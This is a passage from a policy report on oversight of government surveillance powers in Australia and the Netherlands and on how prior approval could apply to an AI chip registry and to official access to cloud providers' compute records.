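Approvers began to refuse some applications. In 2024–25, the AFP applied for seven data disruption and network activity warrants, and tribunal members or judges refused two. They later granted one of the two, a data disruption warrant, after the police supplied more information. Seven cases are too few to show whether the review had made approvers more careful. The number of new warrants also understates how much agencies use the powers, because they obtained one new network activity warrant that year but seven extensions of existing ones.

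Blight recommended that retired judges issue all three kinds of warrant, or serving judges if the government would not accept that. The judges would have access to independent technical advice. Public interest monitors would scrutinise draft applications, argue before the judge on the public's behalf and pass on what inspectors had learned from earlier warrants. A secretariat would allocate the applications so that an agency could not choose its judge. Agencies would be legally required to disclose facts that weakened their case.

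A public interest monitor would give the approver more than one side's account, which the US surveillance court usually lacks. But it would not solve the problem in the Carter Page case, because a monitor who sees only the agency's papers may not notice what the agency left out.

### What the government accepted

The government dated its response November 2025 and tabled it late on February 10, 2026. It agreed to four of Blight's 21 recommendations and parts of two others, and "noted" the remaining 15, neither accepting nor rejecting them.

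Three of the four recommendations the government accepted would let agencies keep the powers, except that the ACIC would lose data disruption warrants. The fourth would let a network activity warrant last six months instead of 90 days. Blight had made all four conditional on the new system for issuing warrants, which the government only noted. The Australian Government (2025) acknowledged in its response that the recommendations it accepted assumed others it had not yet accepted.

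Some safeguards did advance. Since November 5, 2025, the law has allowed prosecutors to share material obtained under a network activity warrant with the defence if it might help clear the accused. The government also agreed that inspectors should be able to share information and that people ordered to help police get into a computer should be able to seek legal advice.

The government argued that all surveillance warrants should follow consistent rules, and that a separate approval body for so few warrants would be impractical, a difficulty Blight had acknowledged. This is a reasonable argument for making the changes as part of a wider reform. But INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose* points out that the wider reform began in 2020 as a two-year project and was still unfinished when the government replied.

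The government's answer on the proposed duty of disclosure is weaker. It said that the two agencies already behave as if they had such a duty, and that Blight had found no evidence of a failure. In the American and British cases, the FBI and MI5 both misled their approvers for some time before anyone found out, so an absence of known failures is limited reassurance.

The expiry date was supposed to make Parliament reconsider the powers in light of the review. Instead, the government said it would extend them while it considered the safeguards. In 2026, Blight made a submission on a crimes bill that touched on the subjects of the review. For a compute law, an expiry date might work better if any extension were short and the government had to respond to each recommendation before getting one, though this is an inference from one Australian case.

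### Advice that ministers can postpone

The monitor can question the design of the approval process, which an approver has to accept. A judge on the US surveillance court and an Australian tribunal member can both refuse warrant requests, but the judge cannot redesign the court and the tribunal member cannot give the job to someone better qualified. Renwick and Blight could both recommend changing who decides and support that advice with secret evidence that outside critics had not seen.

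Because the monitor's reports must be tabled in Parliament, they reliably reach the public. On October 20, 2026, Blight gave the Attorney-General a report on the legal definition of terrorism, and Parliament had it by the end of November. By contrast, the US surveillance court's March 2026 ruling on filtering tools was still secret in early December.

Publication does not oblige ministers to act, however, and they may gain little by limiting their own powers. The terrorism report recommends a narrower definition of terrorism that would distinguish it more clearly from protest and exclude acts in armed conflict. The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* finds the report's case persuasive, but points out that governments often benefit politically from being seen to add security measures. In February 2026, months before Blight finished the report, an opposition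 politician called the idea of removing religion from the definition "dangerous" (Wallace, 2026, *Dangerous proposal to remove religion from terrorism definition*).

It is too early to judge the response to that report or to Blight's review of espionage, foreign interference and sabotage laws, which reached Parliament on July 23, 2026. He considered those laws too broad and worried about their effect on journalists, according to LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*. Some of the office's earlier work may be taking effect more slowly. In 2026, a Senate committee examined a bill to repeal secrecy offences, a subject the monitor had already reviewed.

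The office also depends on the government to appoint a monitor. A single monitor needs no quorum, but reviews can stall when the post is empty. In March 2014, the government announced that it would abolish the office, and it left the post vacant after the first monitor's term ended in April. It dropped the plan after introducing several major security laws, according to iTnews' *Govt names new national security law watchdog*. In 2020, the post went four months without a permanent holder. Blight's three-year term was due to end on November 25, 2026, and the government had invited applications for the next monitor by August 21.

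## The Netherlands: moving a check from before an operation to during it

American, British and Australian reviewers mostly proposed adding or strengthening prior approval. In July 2024, a temporary Dutch law instead ended prior approval for certain decisions in operations against foreign states' hackers. It gave a supervisor the power to halt those activities once they were under way.

### One body approves, another supervises

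The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence agency, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Before either can hack a computer or tap a phone, a minister must give permission, and an independent committee, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), must find that permission lawful. Two of the TIB's three members have wide experience in the judiciary, and the third is a technical expert.

The TIB asks whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as narrowly targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months. To continue, an agency must apply again and report what the operation has produced so far. According to the TIB's annual report for 2025, the committee handles almost 100 requests a week and deals with about 96% of them within a week of the minister's permission.

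The Commissie van Toezicht op de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten (CTIVD) reviews the agencies' operations while they are under way and afterwards. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, it has direct access to the agencies' systems, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. But under the main statute, the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, its findings are normally only advisory. In February 2025, the CTIVD told Parliament that some cybersecurity partnerships between the agencies and private companies were unlawful because they lacked a proper statutory basis. The ministers disagreed, and the CTIVD could do little except keep raising the matter.

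### The argument about speed

Before the temporary law, the agencies complained that the 2017 Act held them back and that they needed to act faster, especially online. The hackers they follow work mainly for Russia and China. An approver wants to know in advance which machines an agency will enter, but a hacker can change machines faster than officials can write a request and get it approved. The ministers responsible for the agencies wanted oversight that suited the stage an operation had reached, according to their official early evaluation of the law, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (Rijkaart and Brekelmans, 2025).

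The 2017 Act already had a fast route for urgent cases. The minister can give permission orally and the agency can start at once, but it must submit a written request without delay. If the TIB then finds the permission unlawful, the agency must destroy everything it collected. The agencies used this route for 5.7% of requests in 2023. That weakens their complaint but does not fully answer it, since a target who moved every few days would require repeated urgent requests, each needing a minister's permission.

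By December 2025, several hacking operations under the temporary law had come up for renewal, so the TIB could see what they had produced. In its answer, the committee told Parliament that it had not seen the significant extra yield the law was supposed to bring, though it was too early for a full picture (TIB, 2025). The agencies could reply that faster access is valuable even if the benefits take more than a few months to appear.

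### What the temporary law changed

The law took effect on July 1, 2024 and expires after four years. Its main provisions apply only to investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme directed against the Netherlands or its interests. Under the 2017 Act, the decisions in the table generally needed a minister's permission and the TIB's approval. The right-hand column summarises the new rules from the law's text in the official gazette, *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (Staatsblad, 2024).

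| Decision | Rule since July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scanning computers for their technical features | The head of the agency gives permission |
| Hacking another machine that the same target uses | The existing permission covers it |
| Tapping a new number or identifier that the target starts using | The existing permission covers it |
| Requesting a target's data from another communications provider | The existing permission covers it |
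| Automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception | The minister's permission is enough |

The agency must notify the CTIVD immediately when its head permits a scan or when it adds a machine, identifier or provider to an existing permission.

Most decisions still go to the TIB first, including bulk interception, for which the European Court of Human Rights requires independent authorization at the outset. After rulings by the European Union's Court of Justice, the law also added a prior check, so the TIB must now approve the real-time collection of data on whom people contact and where they are, in any kind of investigation.

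If the CTIVD considers one of the decisions in the table unlawful, it sends the minister a provisional ruling with reasons. The minister has three days to respond. The CTIVD can then issue a binding ruling that ends the use of the power, requires the agency to delete the data, or both. The minister has three more days to comply and must inform both houses of Parliament.

The CTIVD has the same power over the technical risks of hacking and over the storage of bulk datasets, which consist mostly of data about people the agencies will never investigate. The agencies must delete most of these datasets after 18 months, but the minister can extend the period by up to a year at a time for urgent national-security reasons. Elsewhere the CTIVD still only advises. For example, an agency must normally notify the CTIVD and wait five days before sharing unexamined data from exploratory interception with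 a foreign service, but the minister can ignore any objection. CTIVD (2025) called this illogical and asked for binding power there too.

A minister who disagrees with either body can now appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which hears the case in closed session. An appeal does not suspend a ruling. But if the minister asks for interim relief within three days of a CTIVD order, the order has no effect until a judge decides on the request. The minister has no such option after a refusal by the TIB, although the court can order interim measures itself. An operation that the TIB has refused therefore usually waits during the appeal, while one that the CTIVD has ordered to stop can continue for at least a few days.

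Only the minister can appeal. The court can correct a wrongful refusal or halt, but nobody can ask it to overturn a wrongful approval.

### A target that changes servers

Suppose the MIVD has permission to hack a server that a group of foreign state hackers uses for its attacks. A month later, the group moves to a hospital's server without the hospital knowing.

Under the old rule, the MIVD would generally have to write a new request, get the defence minister's permission and wait for the TIB. This would probably take several days, and by then the hackers might have moved again. The TIB could ask how the MIVD would avoid accessing patient records or disrupting the hospital, and could refuse before the MIVD entered the machine. Under the urgent procedure, the MIVD could enter sooner and the TIB would rule afterwards.

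Under the temporary law, the MIVD can enter the hospital's server the same day without a new decision from the minister, because the original permission extends to other machines that the target uses. It notifies the CTIVD, whose staff can look up the details in the agency's systems. If they object, the two three-day periods could let the MIVD remain in the server for almost a week after the provisional ruling, and longer if the minister asks for interim relief. The CTIVD can have the data deleted, but by then officials may have read it. The TIB sees the operation again only when the MIVD applies to renew the permission.

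### The supervisor had no room for its staff

The CTIVD needed ten more staff for its new duties and secure offices for them. The government had promised both in 2022, but the CTIVD could not move into a second building until April 2025, and its full supervision of the law began only on October 1, 2025. The TIB would not rule on requests under the law unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. The agencies therefore had little or no use of some of their new powers for the law's first 15 months. They tried out the power to add machines, numbers or providers in only three requests.

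The agencies have not used the new rule on automated analysis, because they disagree with both overseers about how much it allows.

### Refusals and interventions

TIB (2025) reported a record 4,445 rulings in 2024, over 30% more than in 2023. It found 159 of the permissions unlawful, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. Both totals rose in 2025.

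| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the TIB ruled on | 4,445 | 4,615 |
| Permissions it found unlawful | 159 (3.6%) | 206 (4.5%) |
| Share using the urgent procedure | 4.8% | 2.9% |

The temporary law cannot explain much of the increase in refusals, because the agencies invoked it in only 70 requests in 2025, 1.5% of the total. Carelessness explains part of the increase. The TIB judged that the AIVD could have avoided more than a quarter of its refusals and the MIVD about 15%, for instance by including information that a request lacked. It linked the avoidable refusals partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. The agencies later won approval for almost 70% of the refused requests after amending them, sometimes by narrowing the operation. The other 60 refusals stood, about one a week. Some of these concerned people or companies that were not a threat but might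 hold information about someone who was.

The TIB and the British commissioners both review permissions that a minister or another senior official has already given, but the TIB refused about one request in 22 and the commissioners one in 555. The gap may partly reflect different practice, since agencies in one country might fix weak requests before a formal refusal and agencies in the other after it. Still, the Dutch figures show that refusals are not always rare when an approver reviews a minister's decision.

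Of the 70 requests under the temporary law, the TIB refused three, or 4.3%, almost the same rate as for all other requests. One refusal more or fewer would have moved the rate to 5.7% or 2.9%, so the similarity means little. The reasons for the three refusals are more informative:

- In one case, the MIVD had not properly explained why the temporary law applied, and the 2017 Act did not allow the method it wanted to use.
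- In another, the MIVD had left out technical risks of a hack that the TIB happened to know about. The temporary law relaxed the duty to describe such risks in advance, but the agencies and their overseers still disagree about how much detail a request needs.
- The defence minister appealed against the remaining refusal, which concerned bulk interception that did not involve cables. On May 9, 2025, the Council of State annulled it because the TIB had misunderstood how far the permission reached and how the MIVD would reduce the data. The TIB had to rule again.

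The appeal corrected a mistake, but the possibility of appeals slowed some of the TIB's rulings. The TIB used to explain what was wrong with a request. Now it must cover every legal element in case the Council of State reviews the ruling. In a few cases the agencies waited more than four weeks, though the TIB says its other rulings have not become slower. The law was meant to speed up operations but delayed some of them, and the ministers now want a statutory deadline for the TIB.

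In 2025, the TIB also expected to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years. It worried that halting the operation during an appeal would harm national security, so it suggested that the agency apply under the 2017 Act as well. The TIB then refused the request under the temporary law and immediately approved the one under the 2017 Act. The statistics therefore include a refusal that did not stop the operation.

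The CTIVD had issued no binding ruling of unlawfulness by December 5, 2025. It attributed this partly to milder interventions, such as talking to the agencies, and said its power to issue orders had strengthened them as a "stick behind the door". The explanation is plausible, and the British inspectors have similar leverage. But full supervision had lasted only two months by then, and the agencies had barely used several of the powers, so an ineffective supervisor could easily have had the same record. The CTIVD's experience with bulk datasets is somewhat better evidence, because its binding supervision of them began before the law took effect, and it reported good cooperation.

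### An evaluation without an answer

In their evaluation of December 19, 2025, the ministers concluded that they could not yet say whether the law had made the agencies faster while keeping adequate safeguards. They were still optimistic, and wrote that adding machines and numbers to running operations had made the agencies more effective, but they based this claim on three requests and on interviews within the agencies.

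The evaluation also found that it was hard to confine a looser rule to one kind of investigation. After a referendum on the 2017 Act, the government had promised to filter out traffic from services such as Netflix and Spotify before the agencies processed intercepted data. The temporary law dropped this filter for investigations of hostile cyber programmes. Keeping the filter only for other investigations would have required two separate collection systems, so the agencies kept filtering everything. The ministers then announced that they would drop the filter for all investigations, once Parliament had had a chance to discuss it. A compute law that set different telemetry rules for different purposes could have the same problem if all the data came through one system, though this is an inference.

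### The permanent law

In late August 2026, the government published for consultation a draft law, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, that would replace both the 2017 Act and the temporary law. It would also merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body, with separate divisions for prior review, supervision and complaints. The two overseers had asked for a merger, partly because their work increasingly overlaps. The temporary law already lets them share information about operations it covers.

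However, in September they called the draft "not in balance" because it would expand the agencies' powers while reducing independent review and supervision, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). They also thought the new body would have too little money and too few staff, a credible concern given the CTIVD's wait for offices. Defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz had promised "robust" oversight, as Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz* (2026) reported.

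At a committee debate on September 3, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *IVD-aangelegenheden* (2026), one member of Parliament said the house would take up the bill in 2027. The government aims for the new law to take effect in summer 2028, when the temporary one expires. If the bill is late and Parliament does not extend the temporary law, the agencies will again need the TIB's approval before they follow a target to a new server.

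## Creating a registry of AI chips

The oversight bodies in Washington, London, Canberra and The Hague mostly deal with agencies that collect information in secret. Everyone would know that a chip registry existed, however, and chipmakers and owners would file most of the entries themselves. Surveillance law is therefore only a partial guide to who should approve a registry, and rules on government datasets and company registers are a better one.

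### What a registry would contain

A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk describes a basic registry of AI chips. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and the makers already mark each chip with a number that is fairly hard to remove. The registry would list each chip's number and owner, update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, and note when it broke or went out of use. The article names a government agency as the most plausible operator, though an international body, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also run the registry.

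Later proposals differ on who should file. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chipmakers, sellers and resellers could report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would check for missing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead puts the duty on owners and data centre operators, who would tell a central regulator which chips they hold and where. It rates this as feasible in less than a year. Owners' reports would also include chips already in use when the registry opens, which sellers' reports would miss. But an owner who wants to hide chips will not file, so a regulator would probably want both sets of reports to compare them.

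The proposals also differ in how much they would record. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied countries track each chip from factory to destruction but share only limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record where the owner uses each chip and for what declared purpose, and would send outside auditors to large sites. It concedes that these chips are easy to carry and that firms make millions of them a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers registering data centres that have no AI chips yet but could house them. A threshold of 1 megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

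*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry covering most chips would be hard to evade by spreading a training run over many small sites, because doing so takes more chips than using a single large cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains why supporters want a registry soon. It urges governments to locate existing stockpiles now, because chips scattered among many small owners would be much harder to bring under control later.

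In the United States, the Chip Security Act comes closest to creating a registry. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary keep a record of where each covered chip is and who currently uses it, and would require companies with an export licence to supply the information (U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025)). Congress had not passed the bill by June 2026, when Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to a larger House bill. The revised text would extend the reporting duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

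Both versions concern chips that go abroad. The revised text does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, and the Secretary's power to demand information for the record covers only exports and transfers in foreign countries. A registry of American data centres would need another legal basis.

### A rule with no suspect

A judge cannot review the decision to create a registry for probable cause, as with a wiretap request, because the decision does not rest on facts about a particular person. Cloud providers, universities and chip dealers would all have to file on the same terms, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything. The government also makes the decision only once, whereas a surveillance court hears many similar requests and can learn from them.

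American constitutional law treats general rules and individual decisions differently. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a case about a tax increase on all property in Denver, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not entitle each affected owner to a hearing. When a rule covers many people, their protection is their power over those who make it. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a requirement that banks report large domestic cash transactions without a warrant. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, partly because officials could see the reports without going to a judge. A registry that only lists corporate chip owners looks similar to the rule the Court upheld, but recording what each owner was computing would bring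 it closer to the extension that worried the two justices.

If a warrant does not fit, four other checks could still come first.

The most important safeguard is legislation, which can specify what the registry holds, who may use it, for what purposes and until when. But the clause in the Chip Security Act that creates the record sets no expiry date and does not identify which agencies may consult it, though the revised text applies the confidentiality rules of existing export-control law.

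Public rulemaking is another option. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes comments and answers the significant ones, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency has not justified. Export-control law exempts the Commerce Department from most of these requirements, and the revised bill keeps the exemption. The bill does require public consultation on the devices and inspections that would verify where chips are, with a proposed rule within 270 days and a final one within a year. But a separate clause grants the power to keep a record, and the Secretary could apparently use it without issuing a rule.

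Officials might not need a new law to create a registry. The *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 US election, considered executive action immediately feasible, although it thought the export-control agency (BIS) had too little money to enforce registration well. A registry could also grow gradually. BIS's November 2026 rule already makes exporters report certain shipments, and a few more such requirements would produce a partial registry without anyone formally deciding to create one, leaving no obvious point at which to apply a prior check.

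The agency can also carry out a privacy assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires one before a federal agency starts collecting identifiable information electronically from ten or more people. But the agency writes the assessment itself, and the law protects individuals, while most entries in a chip registry would concern companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office must approve most federal information requests to ten or more people or companies. Each approval lasts at most three years, and the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks one. The budget office works for the President, so its approval is not prior authorization by an independent body. But thousands of federal forms rely on these expiring approvals, so regularly renewing a registry's filing rules should be workable.

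Under the remaining option, a judge or commissioner approves categories of data instead of individual targets. Canada and the United Kingdom do this for their intelligence services.

### Canada's two approvals for one dataset

In 2016, Canada's Federal Court ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had unlawfully kept data for ten years about people who posed no threat. Parliament responded in 2019 with rules for datasets of personal information that do not directly and immediately relate to a threat.

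As a first check, the responsible minister decides at least once a year which classes of datasets about Canadians the service may collect. To approve a class, the minister must conclude that using a dataset in it could produce results relevant to the service's work. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, then reviews whether that conclusion is reasonable and must approve the class before the service can collect under it. The relevance test is easy to meet because almost any large dataset could turn out to be relevant to something.

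A second check applies once the service has a dataset. Its staff have a limited period to evaluate the contents and must delete certain material, such as health information in which people have a reasonable expectation of privacy. The service then needs the Federal Court's authorization to keep a dataset that mainly concerns Canadians or people in Canada. The judge considers whether keeping it is likely to help the service do its work, which is harder to show than possible relevance. If a dataset mainly concerns foreigners abroad, the minister or the minister's delegate authorizes the service to keep it, and the Intelligence Commissioner must approve that authorization.

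Afterwards, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine how the service uses its datasets. If the agency thinks a search may have been unlawful, it can send its findings to the service's director. The director must file them with the Federal Court, where a judge can make a binding order. The agency therefore does not need binding power of its own.

Canada's arrangement partly addresses the problem that nobody knows a registry's value in advance. The Commissioner approves collection when little is known about the data, and the court approves retention after staff have seen the data and can describe it. Under a similar rule for chips, a government could collect a new type of registry entry for six months and then have to persuade a judge that it was worth keeping. This application to chips is an inference, because Canada's rules govern data that an intelligence service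 acquires, not forms that a regulator makes companies file.

The Canadian record is mixed. In a review published in 2024, the review agency found that the service was not applying the rules as Parliament intended. The service's approach risked creating a parallel way of collecting data without the outside checks in the statute. As in the American and British cases, finding the problem required a reviewer with access to the files. In the same year, Parliament loosened the time limits, extending the evaluation period from 90 to 180 days and letting the court authorize retention of a Canadian dataset for up to five years instead of two.

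### Britain's category for less private data

The UK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* created a lighter procedure for bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Before the Act, an intelligence service needed a warrant under the double lock even for a dataset that anyone could download.

Under the new procedure, the head of a service defines a category of such datasets, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. For a year, the service can then authorize datasets that fit the category without going back to the commissioner. A dataset that fits no approved category needs its own approval from a commissioner, except in urgent cases. The service must consider, among other things, how far people have made the information public themselves, whether an editor has checked it, and how widely known it is. The services must report each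 year to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee on their use of categories.

Privacy campaigners objected to the concept of a "low expectation of privacy" because facts that are harmless individually can be revealing when combined. Data about chips carries the same risk. A company may have announced that it owns a large data centre, and a trade magazine may have printed the address. But a database of every such site in the country, with the number and model of chips at each, would interest a foreign military planner or a competitor far more than any single entry. Sastry and colleagues similarly think that reports of compute use would be an unusually attractive target for spies. If a commissioner approved categories of registry data, the legal test would therefore have to cover commercial secrecy and the sensitivity of the whole collection. The British test concerns the privacy of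 individuals, so a list of companies would mostly fall outside it.

### The American company-ownership registry

The closest precedent in form is the US registry of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. Reporting began on January 1, 2024, and covered tens of millions of entities, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

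Congress approved the registry in advance, with no judge involved in its creation, and wrote the conditions of access into the statute.

| Who wants the information | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies engaged in national security, intelligence or law enforcement | The request must further that work |
| State, local and tribal law enforcement agencies | A court must have authorized the agency to seek the information in an investigation |
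| Foreign authorities | They must ask through a federal agency |
| Banks checking a customer | The company must consent |
| Bank regulators | They may use the information to supervise how banks check customers |

The law also required each federal, state or local agency with access to audit its own use every year, and required FinCEN to conduct annual audits. Misuse could lead to a prison sentence. A county detective needed prior authorization from a court, while an FBI agent only had to record a reason that an auditor might later check. This difference does not seem to match the risk, since federal agencies could search more freely and had more data from other sources to combine with the results. The auditors also worked for the agencies with access or for the Treasury, not for an independent body.

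The registry had two kinds of check on the same records, so it might have shown which one prevented more misuse, but it did not last long enough. FinCEN opened access in phases, starting with a few federal agencies in 2024. In March 2025, less than 15 months after reporting began, it issued an interim rule that exempted American companies. The statute lets the Treasury exempt types of company whose reports it does not consider highly useful, and the Treasury used that power to exempt nearly all the companies the registry covered. The rule took effect before the public could comment.

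The final rule took effect on August 14, 2026, with few changes. *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026) puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9%. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they have to report only their foreign owners. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed. The deletion also covers domestic companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

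MLex's *US states sue to overturn Trump rule removing beneficial ownership requirements* reports that 21 states sued in October 2026, arguing that the administration had ignored what Congress intended. American companies remain exempt while the case is pending, but their reporting duties could return if the states win, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If FinCEN has deleted the data by then, companies would presumably have to resubmit it.

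An administration that disliked this registry ended most of it by regulation, without a vote in Congress, which complicates the common claim that governments never dismantle registries. Drafters of a chip registry would need to decide whether the agency that runs it may exempt most chip owners, and whether an outside body must first review such an exemption.

Smugglers sometimes buy chips through front companies, and a chip registry that lists a front company as the owner is of little use unless officials can find out who controls that company. FinCEN's registry will no longer provide this information for American companies, so a chip registry might have to collect it directly.

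### Checking before and after

The main reason to review a registry before creating it is that it would encourage new uses. The *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, which supports registration, lists as a benefit that it would make later rules on compute easier to introduce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for enforcement strong enough that an unregistered chip could not run undetected, which would turn a list of owners into something like a permit system. Sastry and colleagues want governments to consider, before creating a registry, how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it.

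Governments can also remove legal limits on use when they most want the data. American census answers were confidential by law until March 1942, when Congress lifted the protection for the duration of the war. The Census Bureau then helped other agencies locate Japanese Americans, and historians later found that in 1943 it had handed over some names and addresses. Officials cannot misuse information that the registry never collected, so the prior check should focus on what the registry collects more than on promises about use, which are easier to withdraw.

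Someone approving a registry in advance cannot know how useful it will be. A reviewer could later trace its results, as the US oversight board did with bulk phone records. The reviewer could count how many diverted chips the registry helped to find, how many of those BIS would have found from export records anyway, and how often entries matched what inspectors saw on site.

Prior checks also take time, and sales continue in the meantime. Suppose the total number of advanced chips ever sold doubles every year (an invented rate) and only sellers have to file. If the registry opened on schedule, chips sold before it opened would make up one-eighth of the total three years later. If approval delayed the opening by a year, they would make up a quarter of the total on that same date. Requiring existing owners to file would add some of these chips to the registry, but mainly those whose owners have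 nothing to hide.

No precedent covers a chip registry directly. By inference, the three support a different combination for each type of content.

| Contents | Before collection | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate owner, chip model, serial number, country and transfers | A statute that lists contents, purposes and users, then public consultation on the detailed rule | Independent review at fixed intervals and an expiry date |
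| Exact site, declared use and cloud customers | The same, plus a judge's or commissioner's approval of the category, and a second approval before the government keeps the data | Yearly renewal, informed by inspection of the registry's files |
| Individuals and small owners | A size threshold in the statute that leaves them out | Review of whether the threshold is still right |

Requiring a judge's approval for the basic list would add little. The legal question is general, the entries are mostly commercial, and the company-ownership registry shows that a legislature can set quite detailed conditions itself. The case for approval by a judge or commissioner is stronger for the sensitive contents, though Canada and the UK designed their approvals for personal data held by intelligence services. A new type of entry should need the same approval as the original contents. Otherwise, a government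 could get approval for the basic list and add the sensitive fields later.

The law's expiry date needs care because a registry depends on an unbroken record of transfers. If the law lapsed for six months, chips could change hands several times without an entry, and later filings might never show where they went. One solution would be for officials to lose access to the registry on the expiry date while the filing duty continued for a fixed period, after which the agency would have to delete all the records unless the law had been renewed. The government would then have a reason to seek renewal promptly, and a short political delay would not leave a gap in the record.

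## Access to chip and cloud records

Officials who know who owns a chip will often also want to know who is using it and for what. Cloud providers usually have at least part of the answer in their records, which range from a customer's billing address to an unreleased AI model. American and European courts tend to require a check before officials get access when the records reveal more about people. Their main rulings are not about compute monitoring, so applying them here is an inference.

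### What providers hold and what customers can hide

| Record | What the provider holds | What the customer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, contact details, payment source and internet addresses | The real user, behind a front company or someone else's account |
| Billing and total usage | Number and type of chips, hours rented and price | Very little |
| Workload logs | When each machine ran, how hard it worked, network traffic and log-ins | Some of the detail, with confidential computing |
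| Stored content | Code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Nearly everything, with encryption and confidential computing |

Providers normally encrypt the files they store, but a provider that manages the encryption keys can still read the files if a court orders it to. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also let customers keep their own keys, which leaves the provider with files it cannot read. A chip normally has to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing protects that data by running the job inside an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot inspect. If a customer uses both protections, a provider ordered to hand over training data or weights can supply only encrypted files.

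Neither protection hides billing information from the provider, which has to know how many machines to assign and whom to charge. The provider can also measure electricity use and network traffic from outside.

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) would let monitors collect snapshots of a model's weights but not its training data. That protects people whose personal details are in the data. But the weights may be the developer's most valuable files, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A law that protects commercial secrets as well as privacy would have to treat both the weights and the training data as highly sensitive.

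### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers routinely collect and report some of these records. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was based on two presidential orders. Order 13984, from January 2021, aimed to stop foreign hackers from misusing American servers. Order 14110 added the requirement to report on AI training.

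The first part would have made American providers and their foreign resellers run customer identification programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have similar rules.

Under the second part, a provider would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, payment source, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, but not the model or its data. The proposal did not explain how anyone would determine what a model could do. Lu warns that this could require examining the model or its data, but also reads the rule as covering only what a provider already knows, in which case the provider could comply without inspecting anyone's files.

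Providers would have sent the reports under a general rule, without a judge approving any of them, so the main check beforehand would have been public comment on the rule.

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, questioned whether customer checks would stop skilled attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. A front company with genuine documents might pass the checks just as easily.

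Neither part is in force. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The revocation of Order 14110 removed the legal basis for the training reports, so Commerce would need another one to require them. It could still finalize the customer checks because Order 13984 remains in effect. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists that order among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency.

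### A business's right to object

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by a 5–4 vote because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The city could still require hotels to keep the register.

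This review is weaker than prior authorization because it happens only if the owner objects, which the majority expected to be rare. An officer can issue the demand without probable cause, on a simple form called an administrative subpoena. An owner who thinks the officer has an improper motive can ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register before the hearing, the officer can guard it until then.

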